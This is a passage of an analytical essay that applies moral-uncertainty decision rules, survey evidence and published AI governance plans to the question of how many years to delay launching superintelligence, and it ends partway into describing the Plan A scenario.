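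Each of the 19 hypothetical projects has a scale (the good it would do if it succeeded and the user valued all of its effects), a breakdown of who benefits, and some chance of achieving nothing, backfiring or succeeding beyond expectations. The tool combines these figures with the weights to score every project on every worldview, so a project that helps only shrimp scores zero for the Kantian, whatever its scale. The user then gives each worldview seats in proportion to their credence in it and picks a rule.

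One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. Even so, in a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, it does poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find good enough. When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, the fund did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but still did poorly under approval voting. Larger far-future stakes don't change the fund's score on a person-affecting worldview, and approval voting ignores how strongly the other delegates favor an option once they approve it.

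Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, based loosely on a 2019 survey. Two-thirds of the delegates are utilitarians of some kind, and a quarter of those care only about reducing suffering. They choose among nine projects: three in global health, three for animals and three that address global catastrophes.

| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
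| My Favourite Theory | Mostly to preventing catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | All to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across all three areas, with little for standard health projects |
| Resource shares and Nash bargaining | Spread most widely |

Part of the spreading comes from assuming that funding has diminishing returns. According to Rethink Priorities, the tool assumes by default that a project's value rises with the square root of its funding, so the first dollar does much more good than the last. But the same general pattern appears without diminishing returns.

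The choice of rule affects the results less in Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, which has six worldviews, one of them libertarian. When the six have equal seats and divide money between projects against infectious disease, expected choiceworthiness gives slightly more than half the money to vaccine projects. Maximin shifts money towards antiviral drugs, which two of the worldviews strongly favour. Borda and ranked-choice voting both pick vaccine outreach. Giving utilitarians more seats moves more money to vaccines, though less than the designers expected. Much of this stability is probably due to the designers giving every project roughly the same scale, so that no worldview could have stakes thousands of times larger than the others'.

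The tool's designers spent many hours arguing over the settings and found it hard to agree. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* says that its results are quite sensitive to the assumed scales, and it doesn't endorse those results. Its projects include videos and fellowships on AI safety. Rethink Priorities also doubts that the tool's numerical scores suit moral views based on duties and rights.

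Some rules satisfy many delegates by funding something for each of them. When the choice is a launch date, these rules have to find a single date that most delegates can accept.

### Five delays and two views

Suppose the planner can launch superintelligence now, in 5, 10 or 29 years, or never. A launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's basic model gives the years of life that an average living person can expect under each option. The long-run formula gives the chance of a good long-run future, assuming a 0.1% chance each year that humanity loses its future while it waits. That chance is highest for a launch in 29 years. The figures here are new calculations from these formulas, not published results.

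| Delay | Years of life per living person | Share of the best score | Chance of a good long-run future | Share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1,120 | 100% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 5 years | 1,094 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| 10 years | 1,023 | 91.4% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| 29 years | 692 | 61.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Never | 40 | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |

For a five-year delay, about 88.2% of people survive the wait, and the launch then has an 88.2% chance of going well. The two numbers are similar by coincidence. Multiplying the two together and then by 1,400 years gives 1,090 years, and the years people live while waiting add almost five more. The long-run column shows the 88.2% chance of a safe launch multiplied by the 99.5% chance that humanity still has a future to protect.

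The zero in the last row rests on the assumption that a world that never builds superintelligence is certain to lose its long-run future eventually. This follows if the background risk is constant, but many longtermists would dispute it.

The table shows that the two views conflict much more over long delays than short ones. With a five-year delay, living people lose about 2% of their expected years, and a longtermist gets nearly half of what waiting 29 years would gain. If the delay is extended from 10 years to 29, living people lose almost a third of their expected years, and long-run safety rises by another four percentage points.

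### What the rules select

For expected choiceworthiness without normalisation, years of life are the natural common unit, because both views value them. Suppose that eight billion people are alive and that a good future would contain 10¹⁵ later lives of 80 years each. If c is the planner's credence in longtermism, and E and S are the two scores in the table, a delay of t years is worth

EC(t) = (1 − c) × 8 × 10⁹ × E(t) + c × 8 × 10¹⁶ × S(t)

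If the planner's credence in longtermism is 0.1%, a 29-year delay is worth about 82.5 trillion years of life, a ten-year delay 81.9 trillion and an immediate launch 73 trillion. She should therefore wait 29 years, even though she is 99.9% sure of a view on which this is a terrible choice. She should launch now only if her credence in longtermism is below about one in 30,000.

At 0.1% credence in longtermism, waiting 29 years only narrowly beats waiting ten, and this result depends on the invented size of the future. Huemer's estimate of 100 trillion future people is a tenth of that size. On his estimate, the same planner should wait five years, and would need about 0.8% credence to justify waiting 29. The rule is extremely sensitive to the guess about future population when credence is tiny, but a planner with even 5% credence gets the same answer on both guesses.

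The other rules don't need a guess about the size of the future. The next table gives both views equal credence.

| Rule | Choice | How close it was |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation, all five options | 5 years | 0.944, against 0.934 for 10 years |
| Range normalisation, without "never" | 10 years | 0.760, against 0.709 for 5 years |
| Variance normalisation, all five options | 5 years | 0.60, against 0.57 for 10 years |
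| Variance normalisation, without "never" | 10 years | 0.38, against 0.22 for 5 years |
| Smallest worst-case loss | 10 years | Loses 8.6%, against 8.8% for 5 years |
| Nash bargaining, coin toss if talks fail | 10 years | No other date beats the toss on both views |
| Approval voting, 80% threshold | 0, 5 and 10 years tie | Both views approve all three |
| Borda | 0, 5, 10 and 29 years tie | 2.5 points each |

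Choosing the smallest worst-case loss is a form of maximin. The planner calculates each plan's loss on each view, as a percentage of the best score on that view, then chooses the plan whose larger loss is smallest. The larger loss is 8.8% for a five-year delay, on the longtermist view, and 8.6% for a ten-year delay, on the person-affecting view. The rule therefore favors ten years, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. An eight-year delay would beat both if it were on the list, because it loses about 5.8% on each view.

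The result of Nash bargaining is nearly as fragile, though it looks more decisive. If failed talks led to a coin toss between launching now and waiting 29 years, living people could expect 906 more years, and the long-run chance would be 88.1%. A five-year delay would be much better for living people, but the longtermists would refuse it because its long-run chance is 87.8%, about a third of a percentage point lower. A ten-year delay is the only one that both sides prefer to the toss. If failed talks instead meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, both sides would badly want a deal, and they would agree on a five-year delay.

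Approval voting here uses the tool's default threshold, so a delegate approves any option worth at least 80% of their ideal. At a 90% threshold, 5 and 10 years tie because both views still approve them. At 95%, each view approves only the two dates nearest its own end of the range, so four dates tie with half the votes each. Someone who wants a robust plan, acceptable on both views, could therefore choose either of the middle dates, provided that "acceptable" means giving up no more than about a tenth of the ideal.

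The recommendation to wait five or ten years also holds for any credence in longtermism between 23% and 75%, whether or not "never" is an option. With range normalisation over all five options, the planner should launch now if her credence is below 23%, wait five years if it is between 23% and 59%, wait ten if it is between 59% and 88%, and wait 29 if it is higher. Without "never", the boundaries are 11%, 38% and 75%. My Favourite Theory can't select five or ten years, because neither view ranks either date first.

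### Options that nobody wants

Removing "never" from the list changes the answer under both kinds of normalisation, even though it ranks last on both views. While it is on the list, "never" sets the bottom of each scale. It is so much worse than the other options that the difference between 1,094 and 1,023 years looks small for living people, and the difference between 87.8% and 92.1% looks even smaller for the long-run future. Without it, the worst option is a 29-year wait for living people and an immediate launch for longtermists. Both sets of differences then expand, but the longtermist ones expand more, which moves the answer from five years to ten.

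Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same problem with a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The all-species view scores his applications at 10 for cash transfers to poor communities, 20 for leaflets promoting veganism and 15 for eradicating a disease that harms both people and animals. The humans-only view scores them at 10, 0 and 9. With equal credence and range normalisation, he should fund the disease project. Then a fourth application arrives, for migraine research that involves injecting rats with random chemicals. The all-species view scores it at −50 and the humans-only view at 0. Abdullah has no reason to fund it, but it widens the all-species view's range so much that he should now fund the cash transfers.

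Their remedy is to set the scales without any option that is worse than some alternative on one view and no better on any other. This excludes "never", which is worse than every other delay on both views, so a planner who accepted the remedy would choose ten years. That seems the better answer here, because adding a terrible plan to the list shouldn't change her launch date.

A longtermist might still object to the table's score for "never". If humanity had better than about a 30% chance of a good long-run future without superintelligence, range normalisation would favour ten years even with "never" on the list. Range normalisation therefore gives different answers with and without "never" partly because that option is assumed to score zero.

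The Borda rule's result is even easier to change. The two views rank the first four delays in exactly opposite orders, so those delays tie. Adding a 40-year delay breaks the tie. The 29-year delay beats it on both views, but the shorter ones beat it on only one, because a longtermist prefers 40 years to an immediate launch or a wait of five or ten years. With one point for each plan beaten on each view, the 29-year delay wins with seven points to six for each of the shorter ones. An advocate of a long halt could exploit this by proposing several even longer halts.

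### A libertarian joins the vote

A libertarian only needs to rank the delays to take part in a Borda vote. A libertarian who mainly objects to enforced delay would rank an immediate launch first and "never" last, while one who mainly objects to imposed risk would do the reverse. The table shows the Borda points for each delay.

| Delay | Person-affecting | Longtermist | Libertarian against enforced delay | Libertarian against imposed risk | Total with the first libertarian | Total with the second libertarian |
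|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | **9** | 5 |
| 5 years | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 years | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 29 years | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | **8** |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the planner gives each of the three views a third of her credence, the libertarian view decides the vote because the other two tie exactly. It would do so even with 1% of her credence. The vote goes to one extreme or the other, depending on which libertarian objection she takes more seriously. The objection to enforced delay leads to an immediate launch, and the objection to imposed risk leads to a launch after 29 years. There are good arguments for both objections.

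Range normalisation gives the libertarian less power. Suppose the planner puts a third of the credence on each view and scores the five options at equal intervals from 0 to 1, in the libertarian's order of preference. A libertarian who opposes enforced delay still tips the choice to an immediate launch. With one who opposes imposed risk, the planner chooses a ten-year delay, which scores just above 29 years. But the equal intervals are invented, and they misrepresent any libertarian who thinks some options are simply forbidden.

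### Changing one fact

The results so far assume a 0.1% yearly background risk and research that removes 10% of the danger a year. The next table varies these figures one at a time and keeps the moral views fixed.

| Rule | Original figures | Background risk 1% a year | Research removes 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw expected choiceworthiness, 0.1% credence in longtermism | 29 years | 5 years | 29 years |
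| Range normalisation, all five options | 5 years | 5 years | Now |
| Range normalisation, without "never" | 10 years | 5 years | 10 years, narrowly |
| Smallest worst-case loss | 10 years | 5 years | Now |
| Nash bargaining, coin toss if talks fail | 10 years | 5 years | A lottery between 10 and 29 years |
| Borda | 0, 5, 10 and 29 tie | 0, 5 and 10 tie | 0, 5, 10 and 29 tie |

With the higher background risk, the chance of a good long-run future is 80% for an immediate launch, 83.9% after a five-year wait, 84.2% after ten years and 74.1% after 29. A longtermist has almost no reason to prefer ten years to five and a strong reason to oppose 29. Every rule in the table either selects five years or includes it in a tie. (With raw expected choiceworthiness, a planner whose credence in longtermism was above about 0.25% would still wait ten years.) People who disagree about ethics and decision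 rules could therefore agree on a launch date if they became convinced that waiting was dangerous.

Slower research has the opposite effect. After ten years, the risk from a launch has fallen only from 20% to about 16%, so living people gain little in return for the deaths during the wait, while longtermists still want the longest delay they can get. No single launch date is better than the coin toss for both sides, and the best bargain is a lottery with an 87% chance of a ten-year wait and a 13% chance of a 29-year wait. The rules' recommendations then differ almost completely, ranging from an immediate launch to the longest wait on the list.

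This matches what Rethink Priorities found with its charitable projects. It concluded that, for the kinds of worldview popular in effective altruism, the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as the moral ones. Raising the scale enough could make even an arts charity the top choice on almost every worldview.

### Who is in control during the wait

There are several ways to wait ten years, and they leave different people in control, but a table of delays treats them as a single option. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead for extra safety work. This needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer, with a greater risk of militarisation or a coup. An international ban may avoid some of those dangers if it has no military exemptions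 and inspectors can verify it, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent.

A single company therefore can't carry out the five- and ten-year options in the table. Those need governments, probably several. Government involvement matters to a libertarian who objects to coercion, and to everyone else because a ten-year ban might not end after ten years.

Bostrom gives two reasons why a planned launch might never happen. Officials could postpone it each time the date arrived, like someone who has resolved to go swimming but balks at the cold water every time they reach the edge. Or the people in charge might always be those who gain most from waiting. If they are neither very old nor very ill, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then their successors will have the same preference.

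Even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent changes the results. Suppose that a five-year delay would certainly end on time. Minimising the worst-case loss would then favour five years over ten if the ten-year delay had more than about a 0.18% chance of becoming permanent. Range normalisation over the four dated options would favour five years if that chance were above about 1.3%. A longtermist who initially preferred a 29-year delay should switch to a reliable ten-year delay if the 29-year delay had more than a 4.3% chance of never ending.

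Control also affects how good each outcome is. Suppose a longtermist values a future under one permanent ruler a fifth less than a free one. A launch after 29 years that led to such a ruler would then score 77%, below the 80% for launching today in a world that stayed free. Even this fairly mild preference for political freedom would outweigh the gain from three decades of safety research.

For a nationalist, who wins may matter far more than the launch date. This example uses the earlier scale, on which a national victory is worth 1, a rival's victory 0.2 and a catastrophe 0, and ignores deaths during the wait. If the nation has a 60% chance of winning a race today, launching now is worth about 0.54. If it pauses alone for five years and its chance of winning falls to 30%, the pause is worth 0.39, even though the technology is safer by then. A ten-year pause that also binds the rival and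 leads to a shared outcome worth 0.7 is worth 0.65. The nationalist would reject the shorter pause and accept the longer one, because only the longer one includes an agreement about control.

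## Surveys of moral views and of attitudes to AI delay

The results of the calculations so far depend on invented credences. A planner could try to replace these with the share of people, or of experts, who hold each view.

### Philosophers' answers

PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the best-known survey of philosophers, gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to 100 questions in 2020. None of the questions is about population ethics, such as whether adding a happy person makes the world better or whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. The survey therefore doesn't show how many philosophers hold the longtermist or the person-affecting view.

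Some of its other questions come close. About 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, but a consequentialist can hold either view about future people. In political philosophy, 13% accepted or leaned towards libertarianism and 44% towards egalitarianism. A planner who took the 13% as her credence in rights that limit what a plan may do would probably set it too low, because 56% said not to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, and only 22% said to push him. Many philosophers who aren't libertarians evidently think there are things nobody may do to one person for the sake of several.

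Two more survey results are relevant to premises in the argument about delay. Asked whether they would choose immortality, 45% of respondents said yes and 41% said no. Immortality is much longer than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, but the split is a reason not to assume that nearly everyone would value extra centuries at the full rate. Also, 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 27% thought not, which matters for whether AI successors could carry on what is valuable.

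### How ordinary people judge extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's claim about extinction on the public. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Participants then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. People who mainly mind the deaths should choose the first, which involves four times as many. Longtermists should choose the second, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

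Different groups read different versions. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the second difference, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The full samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% | – |
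| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – |
| Plain, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| If humanity survives, it has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the plain version, most people answered as someone with a person-affecting view would. But in both countries, a short reminder that extinction leaves no future doubled the share who chose the second difference, so the plain answers may reflect what people happened to think of rather than a settled view. The reminder could also have hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. The last version also changes the facts, because it describes a world without war, crime or depression. Someone could consistently give one answer about a mediocre future and another about a splendid one. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average participant expected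 the future to be about as good as the present.

Other evidence suggests that few people hold a strict person-affecting view. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. Support for creating happy people may be mild, though. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a 1-to-7 scale, barely above the midpoint.

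*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* reports a similar result from an online survey. The non-identity problem is that a policy which changes who gets born can't easily be worse for the people it brings into existence. Of the 135 written responses that mentioned the problem, 116 said it made no difference to their answer, and only 14 treated it as decisive. People who raise the problem unprompted are hardly typical, but even they seldom followed the person-affecting principle to its conclusion.

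People can think human extinction is bad without making its prevention their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 63% agreed. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People can easily endorse a goal when asked about it alone and still rank it below others, which is also a problem for many polls about pausing AI.

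### Three figures of 64%

The most quoted result about superintelligence is that 64% of Americans want to hold it back. Three different findings share that number.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, which mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. 64% said that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should until it is shown to be safe and controllable. That figure combines 30% who want a permanent ban with about 34% who want a halt until those conditions are met. Another 16% were content with development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

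In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But respondents could support several approaches, and three had more support than the pause. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73%, regulation like that for pharmaceuticals had about as much, and regulation like that for software came third. Most people would apparently accept a pause, but the survey doesn't show that they prefer it to the alternatives.

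The third and newest, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), reports a poll from late September 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The question was about AI in general, so someone worried about losing a job to a self-driving truck could say "too fast" without an opinion on superintelligence.

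Advocates sometimes overstate these results. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says in the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This seems to rest on the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but the other 95% include those who would leave it to normal business processes and those who weren't sure.

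Still, the general finding doesn't depend on one pollster. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, reported in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the first 64% figure. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in a study opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

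The highest support for a specific bill came in a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, with 68% in favor and 25% opposed. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the bill would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. The pollster asked about both parts together, so the result doesn't measure support for the pause alone.

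A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same month looks less favourable to a halt. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. The two polls are compatible if people distinguish superintelligence from the AI they already use. A staged plan with a firm upper limit on AI capability would fit both polls better than a general halt or a race.

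### Age, health, nationality and politics

On a person-affecting calculation, old people gain from an early launch and most young people gain from waiting. Some polls fit this. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports AP-NORC results in which 70% of people under 30 said AI was developing "too fast", against 60% of those aged 60 and over. But the polls that fit asked about AI in general, and young people also have careers to worry about. On superhuman AI, the Bryson Gillette survey found the reverse, with 45% of opponents aged 55 or over and 39% of supporters aged 18 to 34. CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age.

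So older Americans don't seem to be demanding superintelligence for the sake of longer lives. One reason may be that people disagree about whether much longer lives are desirable. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but only 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. The questions were about different technologies, but some of the gap may come from people who want cures and think an ordinary lifespan is enough.

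The survey breaks down its results by sex, age, income, education, party and knowledge of AI, but not by health. It therefore can't test whether seriously ill people would accept more risk for an earlier launch, which is perhaps the sharpest prediction of the person-affecting argument.

There is little evidence on how these views vary by nationality. Coleman and colleagues also surveyed 143 people in China, and about 70% in each country thought extinction in the next century would be bad. The median estimate of its likelihood was 15% in China and 5% in the United States, though the two sets of estimates didn't differ significantly. Both samples were small and came from online panels, and 59 of the original 202 Chinese respondents were excluded for failing an attention check. The polls on superintelligence described above surveyed only Americans, so they don't measure what the other 96% of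 humanity would accept.

Americans show some national partiality, but it has limits. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the 2023 YouGov survey, a majority rejected each of five versions of the argument "better us than China". The more recent CBS finding doesn't fit easily with this result, possibly because of the wording, three years of competition, or both.

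Attitudes to AI differ more by party than by age. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Even so, 63% of Republicans supported the bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence. These figures don't separate libertarians from other Republicans, so they can't show whether people who object to coercion oppose a halt.

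### Values or forecasts

Party differences could come from different values or from different expectations, since Republicans are also less likely to expect a disaster. The most direct study of this question among experts is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, estimated a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly generalists with strong forecasting records, estimated 0.12%.

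Neither group moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, but one of the best of these was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Their longer-term forecasts were much closer. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and in what form the harm would come, and it would remain even if they agreed completely about ethics.

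Surveys of AI researchers also record forecasts. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. A researcher who gives 10% might support a halt or a launch, depending on whether she gives moral weight to future people, so a planner can't infer from the figure how many researchers are longtermists.

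Values seem to matter more in explaining why people who work on extinction differ from everyone else. Schubert and colleagues gave the plain version of their question to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86%) thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, compared with about a fifth of the public. The group was very small and recruited mainly through the effective altruism movement, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

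The public and experts may make quite similar forecasts of extinction risk. Coleman and colleagues compare their American participants' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction this century with a median of 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. But their American participants typically said the chance would have to reach about 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority, and Chinese participants said 40%.

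The researchers then tried to shift these thresholds. They first asked half of a group of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't make people favour extinction prevention any more relative to healthcare or education. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, but it didn't change their priorities either. These priorities don't seem to follow from a calculation that better forecasts would correct. They might come from a stronger concern for people who are suffering now, but the study didn't examine this closely.

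CBS News found that members of the public who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. The Bryson Gillette survey tested what respondents knew about current AI, and 79% of the high scorers called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48% of the low scorers. But 52% of respondents who work in AI said they supported unrestricted development. High scores and working in AI were thus associated with opposite views on AI development, and people who work in AI have salaries that depend on it.

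### The question that surveys leave out

These surveys asked whether AI is moving too fast, whether a pause is a good idea, and how bad extinction would be. None asked how many years of delay, or how many deaths from disease and old age, people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

A better question could use the ten-year example, in which the risk is 20% today and 630 million people die during the wait. It could ask how low the risk would have to be at the end of the decade for the wait to be worthwhile. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive should say about 13%, while a longtermist should accept almost any figure below 20%.

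Self-interest would make the result harder to interpret. A 25-year-old thinking only of his own survival should accept about 18%, much like a longtermist, because he will almost certainly live through the decade. Researchers could distinguish self-interest from longtermism by asking people to choose on behalf of a distant country with a different age structure. They could also ask again on the assumption that humanity would die out within a century anyway. A longtermist's answer should then move towards 13%, while the 25-year-old's should hardly change.

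### From survey shares to credences

Even perfect answers to that question would show what people prefer, which can differ from what they judge to be right. A dying man may want an early launch and still think it wrong to risk the lives of his neighbours' children. Preferences still matter morally, because a person-affecting planner should care what living people want, and people arguably have a claim to be consulted about a risk to their lives. But neither reason makes a popular moral view more likely to be true.

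There is a case for treating a moral view's popularity as evidence that it is correct. If 1,001 people each independently had a 51% chance of answering a moral question correctly, the majority would be right about 74% of the time. With a 55% chance each, it would almost always be right. This argument, based on Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that moral questions have correct answers. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that they do. A planner who gives her own intuitions more weight than other people's also needs a reason to think she is better at ethics.

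Treating a majority moral view as evidence that the view is right relies on people's errors being independent. If most people overlook the distant future in the same way, surveying more of them adds very little evidence. Even with independent errors, the majority of a large group will nearly always be wrong if each member is right less than half the time. In the British sample, the more reflective participants, as measured by puzzles, were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but skill at puzzles does not guarantee moral insight.

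A reader commenting on *The psychology of population ethics* thought that ordinary views were inconsistent, though they were tempted by the argument from popularity, which they summed up as "500 million Elvis fans can't be wrong". Participants in Caviola's experiments, for example, could approve of adding unhappy people to a population if this raised its average happiness. The reader also doubted that philosophers should defer to people who haven't studied the arguments. This doubt is fair, but philosophers can share blind spots too, and their best-known survey didn't ask about this subject.

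The share of people who hold a view can also differ from the average credence in it. Suppose 13% of philosophers are libertarians with 70% credence in libertarianism, and the remaining 87% each give it 10%. The average credence is then about 18%. Surveys that ask people to pick a side don't record these credences.

The choice of survey question can matter more than any of this. If the planner uses the share of British participants who thought extinction uniquely bad as her credence in longtermism, and gives the rest to the person-affecting view, range normalisation over the four dated options favours waiting five years on the plain version of the question (23%), ten years with the reminder (50%) and 29 years with the splendid future (77%). None of the answers supports an immediate launch, since the rule favours that only below a credence of 11% and the lowest share, the American one, is 19%.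 But if she adds "never" to the list, the threshold rises to 23%, and the rule favours launching now at the American figure.

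## Published AI plans judged under each value view

Surveys are a poor source of credences because the answers change so much with question wording. A planner could instead look for a plan that does tolerably well on all four value views, so that her exact credences matter less. Published AI plans usually address only one or two of these views directly, so readers have to work out how they do on the others.

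### Plans to halt and plans to win

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose one of the strictest halts. According to Bostrom, they want a treaty with no end date under which countries would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition.

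For people now alive, the case for this treaty depends on its proponents' belief that a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom remarks that they regard a launch as far worse than a death sentence for all of humanity, because Americans sentenced to death survive about 22 years on average and the authorities carry out only 16% of the sentences. Anyone who puts the risk well below the 97% limit in Bostrom's now-or-never test needs another reason to support an open-ended ban, such as concern for future generations.

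MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) is milder in some respects. It would let people keep using current AI systems that are safe, so some of the medical research that relies on them could continue. The coalition would limit training runs, track chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Libertarians will object to the research ban more than to the chip tracking. The agreement would last until AI development could proceed safely, so its effect on the far future depends on who judges whether it can and whether they ever conclude that it can.

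Supporters of a race usually start from the national interest. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, aims for American dominance in AI through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports to allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is more directly about superintelligence. He expects the American government to lead its development, and wants the project to guard its secrets well enough to stay clearly ahead of China. The United States could then use part of its lead to work on safety, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence.

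On a person-affecting view, a race that succeeds at least brings cures early. Longtermists have to ask whether the lead would be long enough to matter, and Bostrom thinks current leads are a few months. Some also fear a rival's victory more than an accident. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who opposes a slowdown, thinks China's current oppression of its people is a greater danger than runaway AI. A longtermist could agree that a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction, but would then also have to worry about an American dictatorship.

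### Plans to spread the technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend diffusion mainly on factual grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because firms and people need time to adapt. They therefore argue that governments should make society more resilient to accidents and misuse instead of restricting who may have the technology. If they are right, no single launch could end ageing or humanity, and a halt would gain little on any of the four views.

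Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether they are right. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Buterin supports "d/acc", a programme of defensive technology including secure hardware, software that can be mathematically checked, protection against pandemics and more reliable food supplies. He argues that this work is worth doing whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or becomes superintelligent by 2030. He is also uneasy about any plan under which one side's "good" people would dominate the world.

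Buterin's d/acc seems unusually easy to accept because pandemic defences save living people and reduce the risk of extinction, and nobody has to stop working on AI. But Mowshowitz doubts that such defences would be enough against superintelligence, and Buterin doesn't claim that they would, so d/acc works better as part of another plan than as an alternative to it. Buterin also suggests that people who disagree about AI settle on warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a pause if enough of them appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that people have already crossed several supposed red lines without stopping.

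### A decade under Plan A

The most detailed staged plan is Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. One forecaster who worked on it wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

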